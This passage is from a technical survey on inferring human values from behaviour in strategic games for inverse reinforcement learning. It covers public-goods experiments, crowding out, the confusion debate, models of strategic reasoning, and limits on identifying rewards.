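Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations. They found that the studies had applied different criteria, so they tightened the definitions and reclassified all participants. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report the resulting shares next to the original ones.

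| Type | Original experiment, 44 people | Pooled replications, over 7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 50% | 61.3% |
| Free riders | 30% | 19.2% |
| Hump-shaped, or triangle, cooperators | 14% | 10.4% |
| Everyone else | 7% | 9.1% |

Very few people give a substantial amount regardless of what others give. This is a problem for a learner that describes each person by a fixed altruism weight λ. In the linear game, the cost and benefit of a token don't depend on how much the others have given, so a fixed λ makes giving worthwhile in every row of the table or in none. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* also points out that neither altruism nor warm glow predicts that people will give more when others do.

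If a learner fits a fixed λ anyway, its estimate depends on how much the person expects others to give. Under the noisy-choice rule, someone with λ = 0.5 is indifferent between all gifts from 0 to 20 and gives 10 on average. A player who gives exactly what she expects from others will therefore seem to have a λ above 0.5 if she expects 15 and below 0.5 if she expects 5.

### Asking people what they expect

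The table shows how someone responds to others' contributions, but predicting how much she will give in ordinary play also requires knowing how much she expects others to give. Fischbacher and Gächter measured both in 2010. Participants filled in the table and then played ten rounds in changing groups, earning money in each round for accurately forecasting the others' contributions. They attributed the decline in giving mainly to people's wish to give a little less than others, and much less to differences between types of people.

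Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) asked ultimatum game proposers from a large sample of the Dutch population how likely they thought each offer was to be accepted. A model that used the proposers' own probabilities predicted choices much better than one that assumed their expectations were correct. This is good evidence for Manski's remedy because the comparison tests how well the measured expectations predict choices.

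Any error in a reported expectation passes straight into the estimate of values. If the neighbour who gave 3 expected 9 but reports 6, the learner infers that θ is 9 instead of 12. Even an honest and accurate average can mislead. Suppose she thought the others were equally likely to give 4 or 14, which averages 9. She then gives until the expected benefit of another unit equals its cost:

$$\theta\left[\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1}{3+4}+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1}{3+14}\right]=1$$

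This makes θ about 9.9, whereas adding the average of 9 to her gift of 3 gives an estimate of 12. She gives more when she is unsure what the others will give, because another unit is worth most when the fund turns out small. To correct for this, a learner needs the probabilities she assigned to different totals.

Paying people for accurate forecasts gives them a reason to take the question seriously. But if they also earn money from the game, they can insure themselves against a bad round by forecasting that others will give little. Paying for either the game or the forecast, chosen at random, removes most of the incentive to do this.

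Expectations may themselves depend on values. Pletzer et al. (2018) used a meta-analysis to test two accounts of how social motives and expectations produce cooperation. In the first, people who care about joint outcomes cooperate only if they expect others to do so. In the second, caring about joint outcomes makes people expect more cooperation. If the second account is even partly right, comparing only people with the same expectations hides some of the effect of their values. A person may also give little for selfish reasons and then justify it by reporting that they expected little from others.

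*Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) measured people's responses and expectations separately in a single-round public goods game. Some participants knew that nobody could consult an AI system, and others knew that some members of their group could, though they could not themselves. Average gifts were 9.53 tokens in the first condition and 7.39 in the second, while the share of conditional cooperators stayed about the same. A learner given only the gifts would infer that people in the second condition were less generous.

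Atella-Suri and Kube did not attribute the whole difference to lower forecasts, however. In the public goods game, the belief they report as significantly lower was about how much others would consider appropriate to give. People also felt more socially distant from group members who might use AI. A learner may therefore need more information than people's forecasts of what others will give.

### Fixed and changing partners

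Both the table and the forecasts describe a single decision. When people meet repeatedly, they may also give so that others keep giving, as in the repeated game in the last section. Experimenters test for this by comparing "partners", who stay in the same group, with "strangers", who join a new group each round. If partners give more, the difference could measure how much of their giving is strategic.

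Andreoni tried this in 1988, in a separate paper from his work on large economies, and found the opposite, with strangers giving more than partners. When he unexpectedly restarted the game after the last round, the partners' gifts jumped back up, which is hard to explain if they had simply learned that giving didn't pay. Later experiments have found differences in both directions, so subtracting strangers' gifts from partners' does not reliably measure strategic giving.

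The two designs can also produce very different classifications. Hausladen and colleagues list the results of a 2021 study by Fallucchi that sorted people by how they played over many rounds. With fixed groups, 58 per cent were reciprocators, who respond to cooperation with cooperation, and 9 per cent were "gamesmen", who contribute only when it benefits them. With random groups, 25 per cent were reciprocators and 52 per cent were gamesmen. If the two sets of participants were alike to begin with, many people who seemed to be reciprocating in fixed groups were probably protecting their future earnings.

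Collecting a table before any repeated play helps separate the two motives, because the table applies to a single round. *The signaling role of feedback in the repeated public goods game* used a table first and then 20 rounds with fixed partners. The experimenters reshuffled the groups between the two stages so that feedback from the first would not affect expectations in the second. Someone whose table contains only zeros but who gives steadily until the last few rounds is probably giving strategically.

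### Giving less when others give more

Most people in the linear game give more when others do, while the garden model predicts that they give less. Experiments on crowding out test this prediction by changing how much someone else gives. *Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2017) reports the best controlled of these experiments, which paired each of 85 students in Pittsburgh with a different child whose home had been badly damaged by fire. A foundation gave a fixed sum for books for the child, and the student could add to it from her own endowment. No one else provided books, so each student knew exactly what others were giving and could not influence it.

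Each student made decisions for six combinations of foundation gift and endowment. In one she had 46 dollars and the foundation gave 4, and in another she had 40 and the foundation gave 10. Moving from the first to the second is like taxing her 6 dollars and giving the money to the child. If she cares only about the child's total, she should cut her gift by the full 6, which is called complete crowding out. The average cut was 97 per cent of the tax when the foundation gave 4 or 10, and 82 per cent when it gave 28 or 34. The first result is consistent with complete crowding out, but the second is not. The evidence that crowding out was lower when the foundation gave more is weaker, with a p-value of 0.07.

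The more useful comparison for the free-riding bias keeps the student's endowment fixed at 40, so that only the foundation's gift changes. For each extra dollar from the foundation, students cut their own gifts by about 64 cents when the foundation's gift was low and by about 42 cents when it was high. The free-riding bias therefore exists here but is smaller than in the garden model, where people cut their gifts by a full dollar. A learner that corrected for others' gifts one for one would overcorrect.

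Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues also fitted a utility function with separate weights on the logarithms of private money, the child's total and the student's own gift:

$$U=(1-\alpha-\beta)\ln x+\alpha\ln G+\beta\ln g$$

Here x is the money she keeps, G is now the total spent on the child, including her own gift g, and β measures warm glow. For the whole group, the estimate of α was 0.594 and that of β was 0.021. Someone with these weights and $40 would give $24.60 if the foundation gave nothing, but only about $14.80 if it gave $28. In the second case, a naive learner that took the share she gives as her combined weight on giving, α + β, would estimate 0.37 instead of 0.615. The true error may be larger, because this function implies cuts of only about 36 and 30 cents per dollar at the two levels, less than the students made.

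A single measurement of crowding out cannot separate concern for the child (α) from warm glow (β). With a foundation gift of 10 dollars, crowding out of 80 per cent fits both α = 0.40 with β = 0.10 and α = 0.35 with β = 0.35. It also fits a person who feels only warm glow, with α = 0 and β = 0.80, and gives less after a tax because she has less money. Measuring at two levels of the foundation's gift narrows the possibilities, because warm glow matters more as the child's total rises. Individual estimates indicated that 37 of the 85 students cared only about the total, 33 about both the total and the act of giving, and 8 only about the act of giving. The other 7 gave everything, nothing or close to everything too consistently for their preferences to be estimated.

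Earlier estimates of crowding out vary widely. Among those that Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues review, Andreoni found crowding out of 71.5 per cent in 1993, and a later replication found complete crowding out. Another experiment found either none or complete crowding out, depending on how the experimenters presented the tax. If wording alone can make that much difference, an estimate from one setting is a poor predictor of crowding out in another.

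Two differences could plausibly explain the apparent conflict with the strategy method. Another book matters less to a child who already has several, whereas in the linear game a token is worth the same however many are already in the pot. The other members of a public goods group also face the same temptation to keep their money, so their generosity or selfishness may prompt a response that a foundation's fixed gift doesn't.

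### The dispute over confusion

All these methods assume that people understand the game. A selfish player who wrongly believes that she gets back 1.1 tokens for each one she puts in the pot gives everything, and a learner using the true payoffs infers an altruism weight of at least 0.5. Someone who wants only money but thinks the most profitable contribution depends on what others give may fill in a table where her contributions rise with theirs, and be classified as a conditional cooperator.

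Experimenters test whether fairness explains conditional cooperation by having people play against computers, whose earnings nobody should care about. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* summarises experiments in which about half of the participants still behaved as conditional cooperators when playing against computers, although they had answered control questions. One of those experiments, by Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West in 2016, became the focus of the later dispute. If people respond to computers much as they do to other people, fairness is unlikely to explain why they contribute more when others do.

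The confusion account also explains why giving declines. People start out unsure or mistaken, see that giving costs them money, and give less. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, worked out how the speed of decline should differ if people learn from their earnings instead of responding to others, and found that data from 237 published games favoured learning from earnings. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* tested the two accounts directly by varying whether players saw their own earnings and whether they saw what others gave. Giving declined most when players saw their own earnings, whether or not they also saw what others gave. More than half of the participants also said they were trying to make as much money as possible.

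In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated the 2016 work with modifications. Participants had to answer every quiz question correctly before they could start. Afterwards, when asked how much to contribute to maximise their own benefit if the others had given 30, only 2.5 per cent in one study and 4 per cent in the other answered incorrectly. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences drive giving to other people, and suggested that people give to computers mainly because they follow social norms.

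Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed out that 74 per cent of participants in the second study wrongly answered the question used in 2016, which asks whether the most profitable gift depends on what others contribute. Some may have believed that their gift could influence the others within the same round. In an earlier study with 2,042 participants, about 40 per cent failed a question much like the one Wang and colleagues used, even after a quiz, and confused people fell into different types from the rest.

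In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) added that Wang and colleagues could not show that their instructions had reduced confusion, because they had no comparison group with a lighter quiz. Fosgaard and Wengström also noted that measured confusion changes considerably when the same game is presented as taking from a common pot instead of giving to it. In *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang and colleagues maintained that experimenters should minimise confusion, not use it to explain cooperation.

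Independent evidence counts against the confusion account. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which strategies would maximise their own income and the group's. This had no statistically significant effect on their tables, their gifts or their expectations. If people gave mainly because they didn't know how to make the most money, telling them should have reduced their giving. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8 per cent of participants said they had not fully understood the task, and leaving them out did not change the results. That figure is weaker evidence, because people who misunderstand a game often don't know it.

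The 74 per cent figure is the most damaging to Wang and colleagues' case because it comes from people who had passed their quiz, and it concerns the point on which a selfish person and a conditional cooperator should differ. But it doesn't show that those people acted on their mistake. Wang and colleagues found no significant link between wrong answers and types, although with 72 participants they could easily have missed one. Shen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond a binary theorizing of prosociality*, argue for moving past the choice between confusion and social preferences. Hausladen and colleagues report that many researchers now accept a mixture of the two, but still describe the question as unresolved in 2026.

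The dispute affects what a learner should conclude from play against computers. Suppose that in her table, a woman gives 0.6 tokens more for each token that other people give, and 0.4 more for each token that computers give. If confusion explains her response to computers, only the remaining 0.2 reflects how she feels about other people. If she is following a norm of matching what others give, all 0.6 may reflect her values, and subtracting her response to computers would remove most of what the learner wants to measure.

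## Choosing a model of strategic reasoning

Most records of behaviour contain neither contribution tables nor reports of what people expected. A learner that has only the actions must therefore assume a model of how people reason about one another. Even in a very small game, the choice of model can more than double the estimate.

Take the two-person volunteer's dilemma again, with a benefit of b and a cost of 2. Across many pairs, people volunteer 60 per cent of the time, and the learner has to infer b. Someone who expects the other to volunteer with probability q gets b − 2 by volunteering and qb on average by holding back, so volunteering gains her (1 − q)b − 2. Under the noisy-choice rule with β = 1, this gain equals the logarithm of her odds of volunteering, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Solving for b gives

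$$\hat b=\frac{2+\ln(0.6/0.4)}{1-q}$$

In the mixed Nash equilibrium she is exactly indifferent, so the gain is zero and the logarithm drops out.

| What the learner assumes | Expected rate q | Arithmetic | Inferred benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each ignores the other, with noise | 0 | 2.41 / 1 | 2.4 |
| Each expects a coin-flip, with noise | 0.5 | 2.41 / 0.5 | 4.8 |
| Nash equilibrium, no noise | 0.6 | 2 / 0.4 | 5.0 |
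| Quantal response equilibrium | 0.6 | 2.41 / 0.4 | 6.0 |

Had people volunteered half the time, the last three models would have agreed on a benefit of 4.

### Nash equilibrium

A learner that assumes Nash equilibrium treats people as if they have correct expectations and make no mistakes. Goktas and colleagues look for payoffs under which nobody gains by deviating. Their method adjusts its estimates of the unknown payoffs to make deviations unprofitable, while also adjusting a possible deviation for each player to make it as profitable as possible under the current estimates.

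Suppose the first guess in the example is b = 4. If the other person volunteers 60 per cent of the time, a player would earn 0.24 more per round by never volunteering than she does now. The method moves the deviation towards never volunteering and at the same time raises b, because a higher benefit makes that deviation less attractive. If b overshoots to 6, she would earn 0.16 more by always volunteering than she does now, so the method reverses both adjustments. The guesses can keep oscillating around the answer, so the method reports their average, which approaches 5, the value at which no deviation would increase her earnings.

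The procedure is the same with many unknowns, except that it follows the slope of the total gain with respect to all of them at once. Goktas and colleagues prove that the procedure takes polynomial time when each player's gain from deviating is a convex function of the unknown payoffs, even though computing a Nash equilibrium from known payoffs is hard in general. For games that unfold over many states, they estimate the slopes from simulated histories of play.

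How often the method found the true parameters depended heavily on which ones were unknown and on how buyers chose goods. In the artificial markets where it had recovered both budgets and tastes only 12 per cent of the time, it recovered budgets every time when only budgets were unknown. When buyers spent a fixed share of their budget on each good, it found both in 99.6 per cent of markets. When buyers wanted goods in fixed proportions, it found both in 1 per cent of markets, and found budgets in 36.8 per cent when only budgets were unknown.

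Another version of the method handles data that don't show anyone's strategy directly. It estimates the payoffs and the equilibrium together, looking for a pair that reproduces the observations on average. When fitted to hourly prices and total demand in the Spanish electricity market, it forecast later prices with half the mean squared error of ARIMA, a standard statistical method. This result is useful for forecasting, but it doesn't show that the method recovered the buyers' true values, which are unknown.

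Nash equilibrium is most plausible when people know the game well and the other players' behaviour has settled down. It also requires people to randomise independently of one another, which real neighbours may not do.

### Play that people coordinate

Suppose the two volunteers mostly take turns. In 40 per cent of rounds only the first volunteers, in 40 per cent only the second does, and in the remaining 20 per cent both do. Each still volunteers 60 per cent of the time. When one of them volunteers, the other does so only a third of the time, so volunteering gains her (2/3)b − 2 on average, which is non-negative only if b is at least 3. When she holds back, the other always volunteers, so her choice is consistent with any value of b. The joint record therefore shows only that b is at least 3, whereas a learner that used the two rates separately would infer that b is 5.

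This pattern is a correlated equilibrium, in which nobody gains by departing from their own part, given what that part reveals about the others'. A traffic light produces one. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, built an inverse method on this idea. It relies on regret, meaning how much better a player would have done with a different action. The steps are:

1. Describe each outcome for each player by a few features, such as travel time and fuel used, and assume that utility is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights.
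2. List the possible deviations, such as taking the motorway whenever one would have taken the back road. For each, calculate from the record how much every feature would have changed on average.
3. Consider only predictions of joint behaviour whose largest average regret is no greater than the record's. Because the weights are unknown, this must hold for every possible set of weights.
4. Among the predictions that pass, choose the one with the greatest entropy, which is the most spread out and so adds the least beyond the data.
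5. Find it by adjusting weights step by step. Under the current weights, outcomes that would cause more regret get exponentially lower probability. The final weights, averaged over the deviations, serve as the estimate of utility.

Waugh and colleagues tested this method on seven simulated drivers, each choosing among four routes home, which makes more than 16,000 joint outcomes. The method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations. Counting how often each outcome occurred became more accurate than the method only after about 10,000. The learned weights also carried over to changed versions of the game. With a new road added, the prediction error was 3.1, against 4.2 for a logistic model, 6.8 for a uniform guess and about 2.7 for the true behaviour. The method also beat the logistic model in the other three changed games.

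The drivers followed an approximate correlated equilibrium by design, which favours a method built on that assumption. Waugh and colleagues also scored the predictions rather than the weights, so the experiment tests how well the method forecasts traffic more than how well it recovers what drivers care about. The method suits people coordinated by a shared signal, habit or history, provided the learner sees their actions together.

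### Quantal response equilibrium

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium in 1995. It keeps the correct expectations of Nash equilibrium but lets people make mistakes. Player i chooses action a with probability

$$p_i(a)=\frac{\exp\left(\beta\,\bar u_i(a,p_{-i})\right)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\left(\beta\,\bar u_i(a',p_{-i})\right)}$$

where ū is the average payoff from an action when the others choose with probabilities p₋ᵢ. The others' probabilities follow the same formula, so everyone's behaviour has to satisfy it at once. As β grows without limit, behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium.

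A learner can fit this model by trying different rewards and solving for the equilibrium each time. In the volunteer's dilemma it looks for the rate p that satisfies

$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-[(1-p)\,b-2]\right)}$$

The predicted rate is 56 per cent for a benefit of 5, 60 per cent for a benefit of 6 and 64 per cent for a benefit of 7, so an error of 4 percentage points in the measured rate shifts the estimated benefit by about 1. With 100 independent decisions, the standard error of the rate is about 5 percentage points, so the standard error of the estimated benefit is about 1.2.

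The quicker way is to put the observed rates straight into the formula as people's expectations, as the table did. This also avoids having to work out which equilibrium people are playing, since a model that allows for mistakes can still have several. With b = 6, the game has two other quantal response equilibria, in which one person volunteers about 96 per cent of the time and the other about 15 per cent. If each pair settled into one of these, a learner that used each person's own rate and her partner's would still recover 6 for both, but one that pooled everybody would use the average rate of 55 per cent and infer 5.0.

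The estimate also depends on β, which sets the amount of noise. The same 60 per cent implies a benefit of 5.5 if the true β is 2 and 7.0 if it is 0.5. Assuming the wrong β therefore gives the wrong benefit even if everything else in the model is right.

Quantal response equilibrium is a natural choice for IRL because it uses the same exponential rule as the single-agent methods. The multi-agent method of Yu, Song and Ermon uses a form of it. But quantal response is computationally demanding, and in Goktas and colleagues' comparison of earlier work, the methods based on it have no polynomial-time guarantee. In her review, Bergerson nevertheless judges that generalisations of Nash equilibrium, including correlated and noisy versions, suit human behaviour better than Nash equilibrium itself.

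The model fits best when people have played often enough to know how others tend to behave, including their mistakes. People in a first encounter are unlikely to have such accurate expectations.

### Level-k reasoning

Level-k models replace correct expectations with a limited chain of reasoning. A level-0 person follows some simple rule, a level-1 person responds to level-0 behaviour, a level-2 person responds to level-1 behaviour, and so on. The coin-flip row of the table uses a level-1 model in which the level-0 person picks at random.

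At a benefit of b, a level-1 person volunteers with probability 1/(1 + exp(2 − b/2)). A higher benefit makes this more likely, which gives a level-2 person more reason to hold back. Her gain from volunteering peaks at b = 4, where it is zero, so no benefit would make her volunteer more than half the time. If people volunteer 60 per cent of the time, they cannot all be level-2 reasoners with β = 1.

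The level of reasoning therefore matters as much as the reward. At a benefit of 10, a level-1 person volunteers 95 per cent of the time and a level-2 person only 18 per cent. A learner that mistook the level-2 person for a level-1 reasoner would infer a benefit of about 0.95, a tenth of the true value. It might then describe her as indifferent when she is just expecting the other person to volunteer.

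Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, developed a method that infers levels and rewards together. It starts with a guess at the reward weights. From these it computes how a level-0 driver would act in each situation, then how a level-1 driver would respond, and so on up to a chosen maximum, with the noisy-choice rule at every level above zero. It then goes through each recorded interaction and updates the probability that a driver has level k after each action:

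$$P(k\mid a_1,\dots,a_t)\ \propto\ \pi_k(a_t\mid s_t)\;P(k\mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

Here πₖ is the behaviour predicted for that level, and all levels start equally likely. In the volunteer's dilemma with a benefit of 10, seeing a person volunteer once would raise the probability that they are level 1 rather than level 2 from 50 to 84 per cent. Finally, the method adjusts the reward weights to make the recorded actions more probable, averaged over the levels each driver might have. It repeats the whole cycle until the weights stop changing.

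Tian and colleagues compared inferring the levels with methods that assign one driver the role of leader and the other the role of follower in advance. Those methods assume a driver knew the other's actual path beforehand, and they go wrong when the recorded drivers don't fit their assigned roles. On real driving data from a merging scene, inferring the levels reproduced people's behaviour better. The drivers' true rewards are unknown, as with the electricity prices, so the relevant evidence on reward recovery comes from simulated agents.

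Bergerson points out that the method gives each driver one fixed level per interaction, although the driving data suggest that levels fluctuate early on, as drivers compete to go first. She also notes that the demonstrations involve only two agents, even though the method allows for more. The method also restricts drivers to assuming that others are exactly as error-prone as themselves.

The choice of level-0 behaviour needs as much thought as the number of levels. Tian and colleagues model level 0 as a myopic driver rather than a random one. A rough counterpart in the volunteer's dilemma is a person who ignores the other. With that starting point, a level-1 person never volunteers more than 27 per cent of the time, and a volunteering rate of 60 per cent implies a benefit of 2.4 at level 0 or 3.1 at level 2. Level-k suits short encounters between people with little experience of each other,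 but its estimates are only as reliable as the assumption about level 0.

### People who are still learning

Level-k models describe how people might behave at first, and equilibrium models describe how they behave once they have settled. In between, people try things, see what happens and adjust. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, showed how to infer people's values from their behaviour during this stage without specifying how they learn. They assume only that people learn well enough to have low regret, meaning that no single fixed action would have done much better over the whole record, given what everyone else did.

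If both players in the volunteer's dilemma volunteer 60 per cent of the time, independently of each other, each earns 0.84b − 1.2 per round on average. A player who always volunteered would have earned b − 2, and one who never did would have earned 0.6b. If she has no regret, b must be 5, the Nash value. If her average regret can be as large as 0.1 per round, b can be from 4.6 to 5.6. At a tolerance of 0.16, the range extends up to 6, the estimate under quantal response, because people in that model lose about that much per round through their mistakes.

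Nekipelov and colleagues applied the idea to auctions for advertising space beside search results. Advertisers bid an amount per click, and the auction ranks them by their bids and a quality score. For each click, an advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept their position. The unknown is how much a click is worth to the advertiser.

Suppose that over 1,000 searches an advertiser's bids brought 100 clicks for 50 dollars. By replaying the auctions, the learner finds that a higher fixed bid would have brought 120 clicks for 80 dollars. The extra 20 clicks would have cost 1.50 each, so if she has no regret, a click is worth at most 1.50 to her. A lower bid would have brought 60 clicks for 20 dollars, saving 75 cents for each click lost, so a click is worth at least 0.75. The method repeats this for every alternative bid and keeps the values that survive all the comparisons. In general,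 a value v survives if

$$v\,\Delta P(b')\ \le\ \Delta C(b')+\varepsilon \quad\text{for every alternative bid } b'$$

where ΔP and ΔC are the changes in clicks and cost from switching to b′, and ε is the regret allowed. With ε at 6 dollars per 1,000 searches, the two comparisons give a range from 0.60 to 1.80 dollars.

To get a single number, Nekipelov and colleagues take the value that requires the least regret relative to what the advertiser could have earned. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) uses a simpler version for bidders in an experiment. It tries every whole-number value from 1 to 60 and keeps the one that minimises the bidder's regret.

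Dropping the equilibrium assumption requires little extra data. The error shrinks almost as fast as in methods that assume equilibrium, with a small logarithmic penalty.

Nekipelov and colleagues examined a week of data from nine Bing advertising accounts that changed their bids often, up to several times an hour. For about 30 per cent of the ads in an account, some value per click explained the bids with almost no regret. For the rest, the smallest possible regret was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40 per cent. Advertisers seemed to bid around 60 per cent of what a click was worth to them, so a learner that assumed bids equalled values would have underestimated the values considerably. The 60 per cent figure comes from the model, and no independent measure of the advertisers' values was available to check it. It also assumes that the value of a click stayed constant all week, which Nekipelov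 and colleagues suspect was false for a few ads.

*Advancing Ad Auction Realism* (2023) makes the stronger assumption that bidders use a particular learning algorithm, Hedge, which gives more weight to actions that would have earned high payoffs in the past. This makes it possible to infer bidders' values in many auction formats, but the estimates will be biased if bidders learn in some other way.

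Low regret is a good assumption for frequent, repeated decisions with clear feedback, but a poor one where people hope to influence each other. In the repeated public goods game, a selfish player who gives everything to keep the others giving appears to have a regret of 12 tokens a round, because regret is calculated as if the others' contributions were fixed. A learner that assumed low regret would again attribute her giving to altruism instead of patience.

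### Telling the models apart

Each model in the opening table fits the 60 per cent rate exactly, so the rate cannot help to choose among them. But with their fitted benefits, the models make different predictions about other versions of the game.

| Model | Fitted benefit | Rate if the cost rises to 3 | Rate if a third person joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each ignores the others | 2.4 | 36% | 60% |
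| Each expects coin-flips | 4.8 | 36% | 31% |
| Nash equilibrium | 5.0 | 40% | 37% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 6.0 | 50% | 45% |

Raising the cost would not separate the first two models, because the other person's expected behaviour stays the same in both. Adding a third person separates all four, although telling the coin-flip model from Nash equilibrium would take several hundred decisions. Such comparisons work only if people's values and way of reasoning stay the same when the game changes. If a third person also makes people feel less responsible, the learner may choose the wrong model even though its statistical reasoning is sound.

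### Learning the model from data

Learning how people reason from the same data as their values would avoid having to choose from a list of models that may all be wrong, but it is impossible in general without further assumptions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why. Behaviour results from a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. For any reward, at least one planner produces the observed behaviour, since a planner can ignore the reward and always do what the person did. Even unlimited data cannot rule out these combinations of reward and planner.

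Preferring simple explanations does not help either, as the title says. A person who maximises a reward behaves exactly like one who minimises its negative, and the second description is hardly longer than the first. In a milder case from the volunteer's dilemma, someone who correctly expects the other to volunteer 60 per cent of the time, but tends to choose the worse option (β = −1), would also volunteer 60 per cent of the time if the benefit were 4.0. Most people would dismiss this explanation at once because of what they already believe about human beings.

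Assuming the wrong planner can also rule out the true reward. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* gives the example of a ship's captain who values three ports at 10, 5 and 1 and dangerous waters at −100. A perfect navigator would take a narrow passage to the first port. The captain knows she makes mistakes under pressure, so she takes a more forgiving route to the second. Standard IRL looks for rewards that would make her route optimal for a perfect navigator. This excludes the true reward, no matter how many voyages the learner observes.

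Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well rewards could be inferred under weaker assumptions. They simulated people moving through grid mazes. The simulated people had biases such as short-sightedness, overconfidence and giving in to nearby temptations, and each bias was tested with and without random errors. A neural network learned how these people planned, on the assumption that each planned in the same way in every maze. One version learned the planner from 7,000 mazes with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. A second version was given no rewards. It started with a network trained to plan well, then adjusted the planner and the estimated rewards together.

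Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward by how much true reward an ideal planner would collect by pursuing it. On average across the simulated people, learning the planner scored 90 per cent of the maximum when some rewards were known and 86 per cent when none were. Assuming noisy choice, with the same kind of network, scored 80 per cent, and assuming perfect planning scored 67 per cent.

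Using a network in itself lowered performance. For people who planned perfectly, an exact planner scored 98 per cent and the network that learned from known rewards scored 87. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Their full results are somewhat more favourable to learning. The exact planner did better for all six kinds of people who made no random errors, even the biased ones, but it scored only 9 per cent for some of those who did, and its overall average was 72. An exact planner with the right amount of noise might have avoided much of this drop, so the comparison doesn't show whether learning the bias is worthwhile.

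The most instructive version skipped the initial training in good planning and learned the planner and rewards together from scratch. Its inferred rewards scored 3 per cent, but it predicted what people would do in new mazes, with the same rewards but different walls, better than any other version. It predicted 72 per cent of the actions of people who planned perfectly, compared with 64 per cent for the version that had started from good planning. A wrong division between reward and planner can therefore predict behaviour well, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would suggest.

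All these simulated people acted alone. For strategic behaviour, the nearest equivalent to the mazes with known rewards is an experiment in which the researcher sets the payoffs. If volunteering costs 2 dollars and the benefit is 10, people who ignore each other would almost always volunteer. People who expect the other person to decide by coin-flip would volunteer 95 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent in Nash equilibrium and 71 per cent in quantal response equilibrium. A researcher could see which rate occurs and use the matching model where the benefit is unknown.

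But the researcher controls only the monetary payoffs, not how much people care about each other's earnings. Suppose that people volunteer 80 per cent of the time. Selfish people would do this in Nash equilibrium, but it also fits a quantal response equilibrium among people who give each other's earnings a weight of 0.69, since volunteering when the other doesn't brings both of them 10 dollars. The researcher must already know that weight to learn from this experiment how people reason.

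## Which values the observed behaviour can and cannot settle

Several different sets of values may fit everything a learner observes, even if it has the right model of how people reason, correct information about what they expect of one another and unlimited time to watch them. Suppose Ana and Ben each decide whether to contribute to a joint project with a partner. Ana gains 4 by contributing if her partner contributes too, and loses 2 if her partner doesn't. Ben gains 1 by contributing, whatever his partner does. When their partners contribute half the time, Ana's average gain from contributing is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same as Ben's. Under the noisy-choice rule with β = 1, both then contribute 73 per cent of the time, so watching them for longer won't reveal that their values differ.

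Observing Ana and Ben with a different partner would reveal the difference in their payoffs. If the partner contributes only 20 per cent of the time, Ana's average gain from contributing drops to −0.8 while Ben's stays at 1, so Ana contributes 31 per cent of the time and Ben still contributes 73 per cent. A learner that has seen Ana with both partners can work out her payoffs. Her average gain fell by 1.8 when the partner's contribution rate fell by 0.3, so she gains 1.8/0.3 = 6 more from contributing when the partner also contributes than when the partner doesn't. Since her gain averaged 1 with the partner who contributed half the time, it must be 4 when the partner contributes and −2 when the partner doesn't.

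Values are identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine them, apart from differences that don't matter, such as adding the same amount to the value of every outcome. Ana's values are not identifiable if we observe her only with the half-time partner, because her behaviour depends on an average over the partner's actions. When today's choices also affect tomorrow, another ambiguity arises, even for people who act alone.

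### Values hidden in the future

In a variant of the stairwell example without the neighbour, the stairs are clean next week if the resident sweeps this week, and dirty otherwise. As before, a clean week gives her a reward of 5 and sweeping gives her a reward of −2. Her discount factor γ is 0.8, so a clean week next week is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 today, and sweeping now gives her a net gain of 4 − 2 = 2.

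Someone who doesn't care about clean stairs but enjoys sweeping, and values each sweep at 2, has the same gain. So does someone who values a week of clean stairs at −5 and each sweep at 6. With β = 1, all three people sweep 88 per cent of the time, whether the stairs are clean or dirty that week. Their behaviour fits any pair of values where the value of a sweep plus 0.8 times the value of a clean week equals 2.

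The general form of this ambiguity is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Setting Φ to 5 for clean stairs and 0 for dirty ones turns the reward function of the resident who likes clean stairs into that of the resident who likes sweeping. It subtracts 5 from the reward in every clean week and adds 4 to the reward for every action that leads to a clean week. As *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows, this change lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the resident has no reason to choose differently.

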